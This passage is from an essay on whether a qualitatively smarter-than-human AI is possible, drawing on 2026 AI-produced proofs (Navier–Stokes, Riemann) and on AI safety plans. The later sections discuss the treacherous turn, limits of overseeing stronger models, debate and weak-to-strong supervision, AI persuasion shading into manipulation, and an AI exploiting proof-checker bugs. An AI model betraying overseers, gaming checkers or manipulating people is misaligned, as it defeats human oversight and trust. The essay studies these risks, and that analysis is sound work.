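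A person can also have a correct hunch without being able to explain it. The lieutenant saved his crew before he understood why he was worried. An AI that made superhuman predictions in this way might be far more useful than any expert without being qualitatively smarter on the comprehension reading.

### Sharing knowledge between copies

Human experts can pass on what they know only by talking, writing and demonstrating. In Tetlock's tournament, teams of forecasters did better than individuals with comparable training. Sotala suggests that the teams were still held back because each member had to read much of the same material separately, and because members could exchange ideas only as fast as they could write and read.

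He imagines an AI with several streams of attention, each investigating a different part of a question. The streams would share a memory, so each could immediately use what the others learned, while another stream kept track of the overall question. Copies of an AI could share what they learn in a similar way. Engineers already train a single network on many chips at once by combining the changes that each chip calculates.

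Suppose twelve copies of an AI system each spent ten years mastering a different science. If they could merge what they had learned, one mind would have 120 years of study after ten years, and it could notice when a problem in one field had the same form as a solved problem in another. Twelve human experts might miss this even if they met every week, because none of them would know enough about both fields.

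Copies of an AI that learn different things in parallel resemble Bostrom's collective superintelligence. If their knowledge is merged into one mind that can use all of it in a single thought, the result is more like a difference in quality. It is uncertain whether copies that had learned very different things could merge so completely, because changes that help a network with one subject can damage what it has learned about another.

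### Redesigning one's own thinking

Engineers could make all the improvements described so far. In *Levels of Organization in General Intelligence*, Yudkowsky (2002) argues that an AI could also use its intelligence to improve its own design, and that this would let it reach designs that evolution could not.

Evolution can't plan ahead, so each new part has to be useful as soon as it appears. Yudkowsky gives the example of an eye that needs five independent genes, each carried by 20 percent of a population. Only one individual in 3,125 would have all five, so evolution can't easily assemble such an eye unless the parts first spread for other reasons. A designer can add all five at once. Yudkowsky infers that evolution often finds good solutions but rarely the best ones. He adds that general intelligence is so recent that the rest of the human mind has not had time to adapt to it.

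People can improve their thinking by inventing notation or learning logic, but they can't inspect the brain processes that produce it. In Yudkowsky's example, you can remember a birthday party but not your hippocampus storing the memory. An AI could in principle read its own code, test a change on a copy, and keep the change if it worked. It could give itself a larger working memory or a new way of representing ideas, and then use the improved mind to look for the next change.

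This mechanism would be the most powerful if it worked, but it is also the most speculative. Yudkowsky was writing about an AI that people would assemble from parts they understood. Modern systems acquire their abilities in training, and an AI can't learn how it thinks by reading the billions of numbers that make it up, just as we can't learn how we think from a brain scan. It could still design better training methods for its successor, as human researchers do now.

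Yudkowsky also thought that AI's past failures came from searching for one simple principle of intelligence, and that intelligence needed many specialized parts. Cantlon and Piantadosi have better evidence on this point. They note that in chess, speech recognition and computer vision, simple general methods with more computing power eventually beat designs that experts tailored to the task. If that continues, self-redesign may matter less than Yudkowsky expected, and capacity may matter more.

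### Why speed does not simply replace quality

Even a very fast mind would still need some of these improvements, because it couldn't try everything. Suppose a player has 35 options at every move, about the average for chess, and a program examines all of them. To look six moves ahead, counting each player's moves separately, the program has to examine 35<sup>6</sup> positions, or about 1.8 billion.

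Each extra move the program looks ahead multiplies the work by 35, so making it a million times faster lets it look only about 3.9 moves further ahead (log 1,000,000 ÷ log 35).

Now suppose the program has good enough judgment to ignore most options. The table gives the number of complete moves it can look ahead with the same two amounts of computation.

| Options examined at each move | Moves ahead at the original speed | Moves ahead at a million times the speed |
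|---|---|---|
| 35 | 6 | 9 |
| 10 | 9 | 15 |
| 5 | 13 | 21 |
| 2 | 30 | 50 |

Narrowing 35 options to ten helps as much as the millionfold speed-up, and narrowing them to five helps much more. A program that considers only five good options would look further ahead than its rival even if it ran a million times slower, so its advantage doesn't come from speed. But it needs good judgment about which options to keep. If the best move is among the thirty it ignores, looking thirteen moves ahead won't find it.

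People can learn some of this judgment, as chess students do by studying grandmasters' games, and Deutsch would expect that they could learn the rest. But much of an expert's judgment is like the lieutenant's hunch, which he couldn't put into words at the time, and an AI's judgment might consist of millions of small adjustments that nobody could memorize.

Speed can still produce judgment indirectly. AlphaGo improved by playing against itself, and a faster computer can play more practice games in a week. A fast mind can't replace judgment with brute force, but it can use its extra time to acquire judgment or to build a system that has it.

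### How one form of superintelligence could build the others

Bostrom makes this point more generally in *Superintelligence* by distinguishing a mind's direct reach, which is what it can do itself, from its indirect reach, which is what it can do by first building something else. A speed superintelligence is best suited to long chains of steps that have to happen in order, and a collective one to work that divides into separate parts. He ranks the direct reach of a quality superintelligence above that of either.

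He argues that all three have the same indirect reach, because any of them could eventually develop the technology to build the other two. Humans have it too, if we can eventually build any one of them, but we would take much longer. A team of AI researchers running at ten thousand times human speed would do a century's thinking in under four days, although making chips and running experiments would still take time.

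Bostrom's claim assumes that a quality superintelligence is possible, so it can't be used as evidence that one is. If Deutsch is right that no mind can understand more than humans can in principle, even the fastest researchers would never build one that did. But if a qualitatively smarter mind can exist, fast AIs could build it much sooner than we could. People who accept that an AI could be much faster than us, as Deutsch's followers do, therefore can't leave the question of quality for the distant future.

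## What evidence would count, and what AI results show so far

When an AI does something that no human has managed, it may be qualitatively smarter than we are, or it may only have done more work. In 2026 AI systems solved some of the most famous open problems in mathematics, so it is worth asking what evidence would distinguish these two explanations.

The discovery reading is nearly untestable, because nobody can observe that humans would *never* have found a result, and a blind search would eventually prove any provable theorem. The practical and comprehension readings are easier to test, though no single test settles either.

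### Equal time and equal numbers

The simplest test of the practical reading is to give equal numbers of people and AI agents the same problem and the same amount of time. If ten agents solve in a week what ten mathematicians can't, the agents' advantage doesn't come from having more workers.

If an AI agent outperforms a mathematician given the same number of hours, its advantage could still come from speed, because an agent may get through more reasoning in a week than a person does in a year. To rule that out, experimenters would have to match the amount of thinking instead of the hours, and nobody knows how to count the steps in a mathematician's thinking. They would also have to decide how to account for differences in preparation. A mathematician may have studied for thirty years, but a language model has trained on more text than anyone could read in a lifetime, and it may win only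 because it remembers a useful paper.

### More copies or more time for the weaker side

Comparing two AI models is easier, because experimenters can run as many copies of each as they can pay for. They can give the weaker model more copies or more time and see whether it catches up. If it catches up with ten times the computation, the stronger model's lead on that problem was equivalent to a tenfold speed-up. If it makes no progress however much computation it gets, the stronger model has something that computation doesn't easily replace. This test is also relevant to the practical reading.

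A failure to catch up is hard to interpret, though. Suppose the weaker model has a 1 in 1,000 chance of solving a problem on each independent attempt. With 1,000 copies, the chance that at least one succeeds is 63 percent, and with 10,000 copies it is 99.995 percent. But if the chance on each attempt is one in a billion, 10,000 copies will almost certainly all fail. The experimenters might then conclude that the model lacks some essential ability, when it only needed far more attempts than they could run.

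Extra copies help only if someone can pick out the attempt that worked. This is often possible, because checking an answer can be much easier than finding it. In 1903 the mathematician Frank Nelson Cole showed that 2<sup>67</sup> − 1 is 193,707,721 times 761,838,257,287. He reportedly said that finding the factors had taken him three years of Sundays, but anyone can check the multiplication by hand in a few minutes.

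Proofs are similar, since a reader only has to confirm that each step follows, not come up with it. A computer can even do the checking if the proof is written in Lean, a programming language for precise mathematical arguments. In subjects where answers are harder to check, a thousand attempts may be no better than one. If a thousand copies of a model each propose a different economic policy, people may need decades to find out which was best.

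### Teaching a discovery to experts

Researchers can test the comprehension reading by having an AI teach experts something it has discovered, then checking whether the experts can apply it to new cases. The cases need to be new because people can memorise an answer without understanding it. If the experts succeed, humans can understand the discovery.

If people fail to understand an AI's explanation, the explanation may simply have been bad. A student who learns nothing from one textbook may learn the subject easily from another, and AI systems can explain things very badly. Quanta Magazine's *AI Has Solved One of Math’s $1 Million Millennium Prize Problems* quotes Tristan Buckmaster, a mathematician at New York University, calling the first AI-written proof about fluid equations that a collaborator sent him "the most horrendous I have ever read". He and his collaborator then spent weeks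 reworking the proof and found that it could be explained.

Failure to teach people something would be better evidence if other AI systems could learn from the same lesson and use it to solve new problems, because that would show there was something to learn. If skilled teachers, helped by AI systems, then spent years trying to teach it to people and still failed, the comprehension reading would start to look right for that subject. It would not be certain, because the next teacher might succeed.

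### New explanations, and outputs that are novel and learnable

Aliman holds that no algorithm can create a paradigm-changing explanation. She wants a candidate system to present several new explanations of the universe in succession, each better than the one it replaces, and to do so faster than humanity could. Repeating known explanations, working out their consequences, or beating some group of people at a specific task would not count. Her example of a hard enough task is helping civilisation climb the Kardashev scale, which ranks civilisations by how much energy they can use.

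Aliman's request for a series of explanations is sensible, because one success could be luck or partial recall of the training data. But hardly any human could pass this test. Darwin and Einstein each produced perhaps one or two explanations of this kind, and she would be comparing the machine with everyone at once. A system could fall far short of her standard and still be well ahead of every individual scientist.

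A less demanding definition comes from research on "open-ended" systems. *What is AI superintelligence?* (Salim, 2024) reports that, under this definition, a superintelligence must keep producing outputs that a human observer finds novel and can learn from. Neither condition is enough alone. Random digits are always new, but studying them doesn't help anyone predict the next ones, while a multiplication table is easy to learn but soon stops being new.

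Both Aliman's test and the open-endedness definition require people to understand what the system produces. Aliman says that civilisation must understand all the new explanations before it can draw any conclusion from them. A mind whose explanations no human could learn would fail both tests, however capable it was, so the tests can support the practical reading but not the comprehension reading.

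### What grandmasters learned from AlphaZero

The best-known teaching experiment used AlphaZero, an AI system that mastered chess by playing itself, without studying human games. In *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap*, Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2023) looked for chess concepts that AlphaZero used and people did not. A concept here is a pattern in the numbers that AlphaZero's network computes for each position, and it may have no name or description in words.

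The researchers kept a concept only if it was new, meaning that AlphaZero's games reflected it better than human games did, and if a weaker AI system could learn it from example positions. Four top grandmasters then tried to find the best moves in positions that illustrated the concepts. After studying AlphaZero's solutions, they tried new positions based on the same concepts, and all four did better.

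Schut and colleagues conclude that AlphaZero may encode chess knowledge that is beyond existing human knowledge but "ultimately not beyond human grasp". Four players are enough to show that people can learn some of AlphaZero's concepts, which is good evidence against applying the comprehension reading to those concepts. It is much weaker evidence about the rest of AlphaZero's knowledge, because the researchers discarded any concept a weaker AI couldn't learn, and so removed the ones a grandmaster was least likely to learn.

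The grandmasters also learned from moves, without any explanation in words, so they may have acquired only hunches, like the fire lieutenant's. This makes little difference to winning at chess, but it matters a great deal to Deutsch's followers, who care about explanations.

### The mathematics of 2026

The Navier–Stokes equations describe how fluids such as air and water flow. For about ninety years, mathematicians didn't know whether the equations allow a smoothly moving fluid to reach infinite speed in a finite time. In 2000, the Clay Mathematics Institute offered a million dollars for the answer.

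OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) describes a fluid that starts at rest and, under a smooth outside force, forms a vortex that spirals inward and stretches longer and thinner until its speed becomes infinite. About 10,000 agents running at the same time found the proof 88 hours after the first one started. Another model took 17 more hours to write the proof in Lean and check it.

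According to Quanta Magazine, the agents relied heavily on a strategy by the Spanish mathematicians Diego Córdoba and Luis Martínez-Zoroa, who had already constructed a flow that reaches infinite speed in a related set of equations by adding up infinitely many layers of flow. The outside force in their construction was not smooth, and making it smooth was the remaining step.

According to *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* (Williams, 2026), a language model first settled a fairly well-known problem only in May. The problem was the Erdős unit distance conjecture, about how many pairs among *n* points on a flat surface can be exactly one unit apart. Five months later, in October, OpenAI released hundreds of results at once, an event mathematicians now call "The Drop".

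The Riemann hypothesis, from 1859, is about how regularly the prime numbers are spread out. *The stochastic parrots have apparently proved the Riemann Hypothesis* (Aaronson, 2026) explains it for beginners as the claim that the number of primes up to *n* is close to what it would be if each whole number *x* were prime with probability 1/ln *x*, with an error never much more than the square root of *n*. Up to a million, for example, this rule predicts about 78,627 primes, and there are 78,498. The difference of 129 is well below the square root of a million, which is 1,000.

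On 20 November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis that he had found with the company's model Claude, written in about 17 million lines of Lean. The number theorist Rubinstein compiled all 175,187 files and ran them through Lean's checker (*Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*, 2026). A second, independently written checker then accepted the 1,484,729 definitions and statements on which the result depends. A second check is useful because checkers can have bugs. Aaronson points out that past bugs in Lean have allowed proofs that 0 = 1, and that an AI could exploit such a bug.

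The same day, Alpöge, Buckmaster and a third mathematician, Matei Coiculescu, released heavily AI-assisted proofs that fluids can reach infinite speed with no outside force. Coiculescu contributed to the proof for fluids without friction.

### How much work the agents did

OpenAI's figures allow a rough estimate of how much of the Navier–Stokes result came from sheer effort. If all 10,000 agents had worked for the full 88 hours, they would have put in 880,000 agent-hours, or about 100 years of nonstop work by one agent. This is an upper limit, because OpenAI moved agents over from other problems along the way.

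A person working 2,000 hours a year would take 440 years to put in as many hours as the agents did, and 44 people would take a decade. Mathematicians as a group may well have spent that many hours on the equations of fluid flow. By this measure, the agents did in four days what a field does in decades, which could be due to the number of agents as much as to the quality of their thinking.

The calculation looks different if we count words. The agents produced about 130 billion tokens (words or pieces of words) while working on Navier–Stokes. That is at least 148,000 tokens per agent-hour, or very roughly 110,000 words, about twelve times what a person says in an hour of steady talking. One person would need more than 1,200 years of nonstop talking to match the total. Each agent was also fast, so a fair comparison with 10,000 mathematicians would give the mathematicians much longer than 88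 hours.

The agents' earlier success with the Euler equations, which describe fluids without friction, is harder to explain by the number of agents. Nearly 100 agents proved in about 50 hours that such a fluid can reach infinite speed with no outside force. That is at most 5,000 agent-hours, or two and a half years of one person's working time. Even multiplying by twelve to allow for the agents' speed gives only about thirty years, no more than a small research group works in a decade. The agents may have used each hour better than people do, but they could also read everything the field had published, including the work of Córdoba and Martínez-Zoroa, so they avoided most of the effort that had gone into reaching that point.

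A run with an older model would help to show whether the agents succeeded because of the new model's quality or because of their numbers and speed. OpenAI says it decided to try the problem partly because of a "step change" in its new model's performance, and it switched the agents to a further trained version during the effort. If 10,000 agents using the older model had failed with the same prompts and number of tokens, quality would be the better explanation. OpenAI mentions no such run. It says the agents attempted all the open Millennium Prize problems and solved only one, so numbers and speed were not enough for the others in the time they had.

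Alpöge spent months guiding Claude to the Riemann proof, whereas most of the hundreds of results OpenAI released in October needed only a single prompt, according to a Quanta Magazine comparison cited in *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean* (Torres, 2026). The Riemann proof can show that a person and an AI together did what neither people nor earlier AI systems had managed, but because an expert took part throughout, it can't show how Claude would compare with mathematicians working on their own.

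### How well mathematicians understand the proofs

Mathematicians believed OpenAI's Navier–Stokes proof was correct, but at first they learned very little from it. NPR's *AI solved one of math's hardest problems. Humanity learned nothing (so far)* (2026) quotes James Maynard of Oxford, who found it "very difficult to really extract any human understanding" from the 166-page manuscript. Javier Gómez-Serrano of Brown University said the paper "is not written for humans".

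In *After Math*, De Toffoli and Duede (2026) distinguish two notions of proof. A logical proof is one that a machine can check without understanding it. An intelligible proof contains ideas that mathematicians can grasp, pass on and use elsewhere. Mathematicians used to produce both together, because nobody could construct a very complicated logical proof without first having some of the ideas that made it work. De Toffoli and Duede argue that AI can now produce a logical proof without an intelligible one, and that a checked answer is therefore not yet a solution.

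People do want more than certainty from a proof, but the lack of an intelligible proof is weak evidence that none can exist. In less than three months, Lei and Ren's *A Simplified Proof of Finite-time Blowup of Navier-Stokes with Smooth Forcing* (2026) had reworked OpenAI's argument. It replaced an infinite sum of successive corrections with a finite construction and eliminated three stages of the argument. Much of what made the original hard to follow was evidently unnecessary.

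*Extending the Córdoba-Martínez-Zoroa IPM Blow-Up to Uniformly Space-Time Smooth Forcing* (2026), a paper on fluid flowing through porous material, describes a similar experience. Claude first produced an "overly complicated version", which the researchers simplified with many ideas of their own.

Torres reports that three mathematicians, Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen, argue that the Navier–Stokes manuscript doesn't correspond to the proof that the computer checked in Lean. If they are right, readers who struggled with the manuscript were struggling with a different argument from the one Lean accepted.

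UCLA mathematician Terence Tao ranks the three results of 20 November by how well people have "digested" them (Tao 2026, *Unforced Euler singularity, unforced Navier-Stokes singularity, and the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*). The proof for frictionless fluids comes first because it is already readable. The new Navier–Stokes proof comes second because its strategy is broadly clear but it needs a proper write-up. The Riemann proof comes last because it existed only as code.

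Tao's ranking seems to reflect how much work people had put into explaining each result. In September, Tao (2026) had described learning the key ideas of an earlier AI-assisted proof about fluids when Buckmaster explained them over the phone, which suggests that those ideas were not beyond human understanding.

The Riemann proof is a harder case. It draws on a very wide range of modern number theory, and Aaronson expects that mathematicians will probably take years to distil its ideas. But its length made it seem much more difficult than it is. *Human Mathematicians Can't Understand the AI Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Landymore, 2026) reports that Alpöge deliberately made the code long because he found big numbers funny. He had said that a written version would exceed 250,000 pages, then admitted that he was joking and the real figure was about 60,000.

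Within five days of the announcement, Luke Sernau and colleagues at Anthropic had rewritten the proof with Claude in about 76,000 lines, less than half a percent of the original. The journalist Jay (2026) reports in *刚刚，黎曼猜想证明代码暴砍了99.5%！只剩7.6万行* that the final argument took up 6.6 percent of the original code. The rest of that code built the tools the argument needed, including many established theories that nobody had yet written in Lean.

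Rubinstein has also used AI systems to help write a guide for human readers, which reached 265 pages two days after the announcement. So far, it reduces the Riemann hypothesis to thirteen statements in classical terms but doesn't fully prove any of them. Still, it shows that people can follow the outline, and nobody has yet pointed to a step that can't be explained.

These results give little support to the comprehension reading, but they fit one form of the practical reading quite well. AI systems are producing proofs faster than people can learn them. Five days before OpenAI's announcement, Tao (2026) warned that a mostly AI-generated solution to Navier–Stokes could spoil the problem as a source of further advances. Mathematicians could probably learn any one of the new proofs, but while they spend years on the Riemann hypothesis, AI systems will keep producing more.

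### Uneven ability

An AI can be far better than people at one part of a task and oddly bad at another. Salim gives the example of DALL-E, which makes pictures from written descriptions. It could rank above 99 percent of people, because they couldn't have drawn what it drew, or much lower, because it also produced mutant hands and impossible objects.

Even rare errors matter when a system has to be right every time. If a system is right 97 percent of the time and its errors are independent, it will get five tries in a row right only 86 percent of the time. More attempts or thinking time can reduce such errors, but they may not help a system that misreads a picture.

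Uneven ability supports the objection that intelligence has many dimensions, since a model can be superhuman in one and unreliable in another. But weaknesses outside mathematics don't count against a difference in kind within it.

Outside mathematics, forecasting would suit a test with equal numbers of people and AI systems, because forecasts can eventually be checked against events. Suppose ten professional forecasters and ten AI systems answered the same questions about world events and tied. Both teams might be near the limit of what anyone can predict, or the AI systems might be improving quickly and about to overtake the forecasters. Repeating the test with newer systems would help show which, because they could do little better if both teams were already near the limit.

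Expert opinion isn't a reliable guide to where a limit lies. In 1960 the mathematician Andrey Kolmogorov conjectured that multiplying two *n*-digit numbers requires about *n*<sup>2</sup> steps, as the school method does. Within a week a student, Anatoly Karatsuba, found a method that takes about *n*<sup>1.585</sup> steps. For two 1,000-digit numbers, that is roughly 57,000 steps instead of a million, ignoring constant factors.

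### Claims that the results have overtaken

AI can now discover new things. The proofs it found in 2026 were not in any training data, because nobody had found them before. Salim's 2024 article cited leading models' significant trouble with genuine mathematical reasoning as a sign that superintelligence was not imminent. That evidence is now out of date, whether or not the conclusion is right.

Forecasts have been no more accurate. According to Williams, Tao had recently speculated that an AI-assisted proof of the Riemann hypothesis might come in 2050. Forecasters with strong track records had given AI a 10 percent chance of solving another Millennium problem by the end of 2026.

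The results are also hard to reconcile with the strict view that a being can create either any knowledge or none. On that view, either a system that settled Navier–Stokes created no knowledge, or it is already a universal explainer. *The Critical Rationalist View* credited AlphaGo's programmers with the knowledge, but that is less convincing when the programmers didn't know how to solve the problem and the solution is new mathematics. Human mathematicians also build on other people's work, so crediting Córdoba and Martínez-Zoroa with part of the solution doesn't by itself show that the system created no knowledge.

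Collins's position holds up better, because he ruled out genuine discoveries by AI only in open-ended science. A theorem that Lean can check belongs to a closed domain with fixed rules, at least once someone has stated the theorem. Williams similarly cautions that a model's ability to prove the Riemann hypothesis may not extend far beyond abstract subjects such as mathematics and programming, and that the same model might struggle to plan a wedding.

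Aliman can also say that nobody has met her demand, because a proof works out what follows from accepted axioms, and she has always allowed that algorithms can do this quickly. But the mathematician Yates (2026), in *The fallout from the proof of the Riemann hypothesis*, thinks people will remember the proof as the moment when AI overtook humans in arguably the hardest kind of thinking humans do. If proving the Riemann hypothesis counts as working out consequences, so does most of what mathematicians have done, and a machine that did only that could still far surpass mathematicians.

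## Whether safety planning needs the idea of a Type III AI

Safety planners need a distinction only if it would change what they do. A building code doesn't separate fires started by candles from those started by cigarettes, because the same sprinklers put out both. Many people who reject the idea of a Type III AI accept that AI is dangerous, but they think the same precautions would make sense whether or not a qualitatively superintelligent AI is possible.

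### The case for stopping at two types

In the "eternal creativity" approach to AI safety, the only distinction that matters is whether a system can consciously create explanations.

Type I systems are dangerous because people misuse them or design them badly. In their 2020 conference paper, Aliman and colleagues call malicious design the most important problem in AI safety. It can be very easy to do, because engineers often give an AI a score to maximize, and someone could make a system that protects people harm them instead by changing a plus sign to a minus. Aliman and colleagues want people to prevent such harms where they can and to have ways to correct the rest quickly.

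They apply the same reasoning to the "treacherous turn", in which an AI behaves well until it is strong enough to turn on people. They argue that a Type I system can't betray anyone, so if one seemed to, the cause would be a design mistake. A Type II system could betray people. The difference matters for deciding whom to blame, but either way the precautions would include testing how a system behaves once it has the chance to do harm.

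A Type II AI would be unpredictable in the way people are, because its behaviour would depend on ideas it had not yet had. Aliman and colleagues conclude that we couldn't control such an AI even if it were no more intelligent than we are. They think it would deserve the same rights as a human, and that banning it wouldn't stop malicious people from building it. The precautions they propose include granting it personhood, giving it reliable knowledge early in its development, and forming international teams to respond if it turns malicious.

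If all of this already applies to an AI of human intelligence, a Type III AI adds nothing to the list. We couldn't control it, but we couldn't control a less intelligent Type II AI either. Aliman and colleagues therefore say in their other 2020 paper that superintelligence is "not of distinctive interest" under eternal creativity.

Other writers give further reasons for caution that don't depend on a difference in kind. *Human ≠ AGI* points out that an AI doesn't have to be general to be dangerous, because it only needs to be better than humans in a few strategic areas. *Keep the Future Human* (2023), which argues against building superintelligence, asks readers to imagine, as a bare minimum, many AIs that are each well ahead of the best human experts and run at 100 times human speed. Such a group would do a century of expert work in a year, which would be alarming even if people could eventually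 understand all of it.

The two-type view wrongly treats control as all or nothing. Nobody can predict a burglar's next idea, but detectives can usually work out afterwards how the burglar got in, and shopkeepers can then buy better locks. A team responding to a malicious Type II AI would work in much the same way. If a Type III AI's plans relied on ideas that no person could follow even afterwards, the team wouldn't know what to fix. Planners would therefore want to know that a Type III AI could make some existing precautions useless, even if it didn't call for new ones.

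A plan can also depend on there being no Type III AI, even if it never mentions one. *AI as normal technology* calls superintelligence, as usually conceived, incoherent, and describes a future in which people and organisations stay in control and spend a growing share of their working time controlling AI. That plan is reasonable if people can understand what the AI does. On the comprehension reading, a Type III AI has explanations that nobody could teach us, so many of those workers would be supervising something they couldn't judge.

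### The AI safety paradox

Aliman and colleagues argue that we can't fully control an AI and also fully align its values with ours. They call this the AI safety paradox and describe control and value alignment as "conjugate requirements". Physicists use "conjugate" for pairs such as position and momentum, where the more definite a particle's position is, the less definite its momentum can be.

In this trade-off, Type I systems are comparatively easy to control but don't understand human morality well enough to share it. Type II systems could understand our values, argue with us about them and help us form new ones, but anything able to do that could also decide to disobey.

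For example, a robot nurse that obeys every order will also obey a mistaken one. One that understands what an order is for may refuse a mistaken order, but it may also wrongly refuse a correct one, so the hospital can't have a nurse that refuses only the orders that turn out to be mistakes.

The paradox is a useful warning, but Aliman and colleagues themselves call it metaphorical. Physicists have a formula for the tradeoff between certainty about position and certainty about momentum, but nobody has one for control and alignment, and parents and employers get a fair amount of both control and alignment. Language models have also become able to discuss moral questions in detail since 2020. Either Type I systems can model human morality better than Aliman and colleagues expected, or the models are only repeating what people have written, and it's hard to tell which.

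The paradox includes no claim about how intelligent the AI is, so it seems to support the view that Type III is superfluous. But the hopeful half of it, in which humans and AIs work out values together, requires each side to understand the other. If an AI had moral ideas that we couldn't follow, we couldn't tell whether it was persuading or manipulating us. We would give up control to a human-level Type II AI but might gain shared values in return, whereas we could lose control to an AI beyond our comprehension without knowing whether we had gained anything.

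### Artificial stupidity

Supporters of artificial stupidity would avoid the problem by capping AI at human ability. They would limit its hardware and build in some of the biases that lead people to make predictable mistakes.

*Building Safer AGI by introducing Artificial Stupidity* suggests using human figures as a ceiling for AI, such as an estimate that the brain performs at most about 10<sup>17</sup> operations per second. It also considers more than 10 gigabytes of storage unsafe, because an AI with that much could keep a copy of Wikipedia and be "qualitatively superintelligent" in the sense of having direct access to all human knowledge. Anyone with a phone would also meet that standard, so the paper is using the phrase for something much weaker than the comprehension reading.

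These limits date from 2018, and developers have since gone far past them. A model with a trillion parameters, stored at one byte each, takes up 1,000 gigabytes. A hundred current AI chips can together perform about 10<sup>17</sup> operations per second, and large data centres have many thousands of them. Adopting these limits now would mean giving up systems that people already use.

Unlike eternal creativity, artificial stupidity needs the idea of a qualitatively smarter AI, because hardware limits alone wouldn't prevent one. *Building Safer AGI* assumes that additional software limits would prevent one, but doesn't explain how they would work. It also argues that describing the limits of human thought precisely is at least as hard as passing a general Turing test, in which a machine has to answer any question as a person would. Programmers would therefore need something like human-level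 AI before they could specify those limits exactly.

The two approaches also disagree about what a limit would achieve. On the eternal creativity view, a Type II AI limited to human level is still as uncontrollable as a person. That is true, but one uncontrollable person usually does much less damage than one uncontrollable superintelligence would. The limit would also have to cover the number of copies, because ten million AIs, each no smarter than an average adult, could outperform every human organisation.

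### Services instead of a single mind

It might be possible to get most of the benefits of superintelligence without building a mind that people would have to understand. In *Reframing Superintelligence*, Drexler (2019) argues that researchers have wrongly pictured advanced AI as a single agent with goals of its own. He expects AI to develop as a growing collection of services, each doing a particular kind of task. Some services would develop new ones, so the collection could eventually do almost everything people want done, at a superhuman level.

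One of Drexler's examples is a service that could translate between every pair of languages better than any human, using broad knowledge of the world, without having any plans for the world. He also argues that people can control a service without understanding its inner workings, by limiting the information and resources it receives. They could also have services check one another, and he thinks it would be easy to keep the services from colluding.

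Developers have since built many agents, such as the 10,000 that OpenAI set to work on the Navier–Stokes problem. This is compatible with Drexler's model, because he counts agents as one kind of product that the services can provide. Those agents had a specific task, and they finished it by producing a proof, without taking control from people.

Drexler's proposal makes a Type III AI less necessary, but it doesn't remove the comprehension gap. Suppose a service designs a drug using biology that no person can follow. Doctors could still test the drug on patients, because they can see who recovers. People couldn't test a plan for reorganising the world economy this way, because they would have only one economy to try it on. They could ask another service to check the plan, but they would have to trust that service. Drexler says that his model would reduce the problem of controlling powerful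 agents without solving it, and that the services could help someone build a dangerous agent.

### Plans that rely on human judgment

Some safety plans give human judgment a much larger role. *ASI Safety*, a chapter of CeSIA's textbook, describes OpenAI's 2023 plan to have AI systems work out how to align superintelligence. OpenAI would train AIs with human feedback, train other AIs to help people evaluate the results, and finally train AIs to do alignment research. Human researchers would spend their time reviewing that research.

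The plan relies on checking being easier than creating. According to the textbook, it generally is, but it can still be very hard, and it is unclear how anyone would evaluate a thousand complicated alignment plans. On the practical reading, the problem is workload, and people could study the most promising plans and leave the rest. On the comprehension reading, even a lifetime spent on one plan might not be enough to tell whether it was safe.

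An AI could explain its plan in simpler terms, but *Unexplainability and Incomprehensibility of Artificial Intelligence* argues that the more accurate an explanation is, the less comprehensible it is. This isn't always true, since a good teacher can make an explanation clearer without making it less accurate. But the paper convincingly warns that people who get used to accepting an AI's answers without an explanation won't notice if the answers become wrong or manipulative.

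Researchers can study a small version of the problem by having weaker AI models supervise stronger ones. In 2023 Collin Burns and colleagues at OpenAI trained GPT-4 on answers from a model about as capable as GPT-2, which made many mistakes. They added an incentive for GPT-4 to keep its own confident answers when these differed from the supervisor's. GPT-4 then did about as well as GPT-3.5 on language tasks, much better than its supervisor but worse than when trained on correct answers.

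In a 2024 experiment by Akbir Khan and colleagues, two AI models argued for different answers to a question about a story that the judge hadn't read. Human judges picked the right answer 88 percent of the time after a debate, compared with 60 percent when they saw no arguments. This is encouraging, but the judges could have understood the story if they had read it, so the experiment can't show whether debate would help people judge an idea they are unable to understand.

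Joshua Engels and colleagues (2025) estimated how often oversight would succeed across a larger gap. They used Elo ratings, the system that ranks chess players, and considered a model rated 400 points above its overseer. In chess, a player with that lead scores about 91 percent of the possible points. They estimated that even with intermediate models, each overseeing one slightly stronger than itself, oversight would succeed 52 percent of the time in a debate game but only 10 percent in a game about finding malicious code. The estimated success rates were lower for still stronger models.

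Plans that rely on weak supervisors therefore have a problem even if no Type III AI is possible, because a large enough difference in ordinary ability can defeat an overseer who could, in principle, have understood everything. Under the comprehension reading, there is the further problem that more time and better teaching wouldn't help the overseer.

### What ants could ask of humans

Being able to check an AI's work would not be enough if people didn't know what to ask for. In *What Would It Look Like to Align Humans with Ants?*, the computer scientist Conitzer imagines that ants have successfully aligned humans with ant interests, and asks whether the ants would be satisfied with the result.

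In his first story, humans do the jobs that ants understand, such as building bridges for the colony and killing anteaters. When a disease strikes, the humans don't know what to do, because the ants never had a reason to ask for medicine. In the second, the humans are free to act on their own and get great satisfaction from killing anteaters that threaten a colony. They end up farming anteaters and releasing them next to the ants so they have more to kill. The ants have no concept of a farm, so they couldn't have ruled this out beforehand, and nobody could explain it to them afterwards.

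More restrictions don't solve the problem. If the humans can only give advice, they can tell the ants where to find food but can't get them to understand infection. If they can take only actions that ants would recognise, they can lead a sick ant away from the colony but can't develop a drug against the fungus that is killing it. In another story, the humans must never alter the anthill but can do anything else to protect it, so they fill the galaxy with laboratories devoted to the safety of ants on one planet. This rule doesn't allow for the possibility that the ants might have liked to see other planets themselves.

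In the last story, a council tries to work out what ants would want if they understood everything that humans understand. It decides that some ants would like to travel at close to the speed of light to watch other colonies develop faster. Conitzer doubts that such questions have an answer, because an ant that understood relativity would be a very different creature from an ant.

Deutsch's followers can reply, as they do about chimpanzees, that people can learn new concepts, which is a fair objection to the comparison. Someone from 1700 couldn't have told us what rules they wanted for gene editing, but they could have formed an opinion after a few years of lessons. If we are in that position, an AI could describe its options and wait for us to learn enough to choose. Conitzer considers the possibility that nothing important lies beyond human understanding, but doesn't see how anyone could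 be confident of it. He mentions, as some evidence against it, that physicists still have no good intuitive grasp of quantum theory after a century. But they use the theory very successfully, so they may lack intuition more than understanding.

Conitzer also suspects that many alignment researchers don't have this kind of AI in mind. They may be thinking of one that is vastly better than us at a few things. Such an AI could, for example, suddenly release an organism that killed everyone while still being worse than us at inventing scientific theories. He thinks it makes sense to prepare for such an AI, which could arrive before any true superintelligence. People who reject Type III AI largely agree with him on this.

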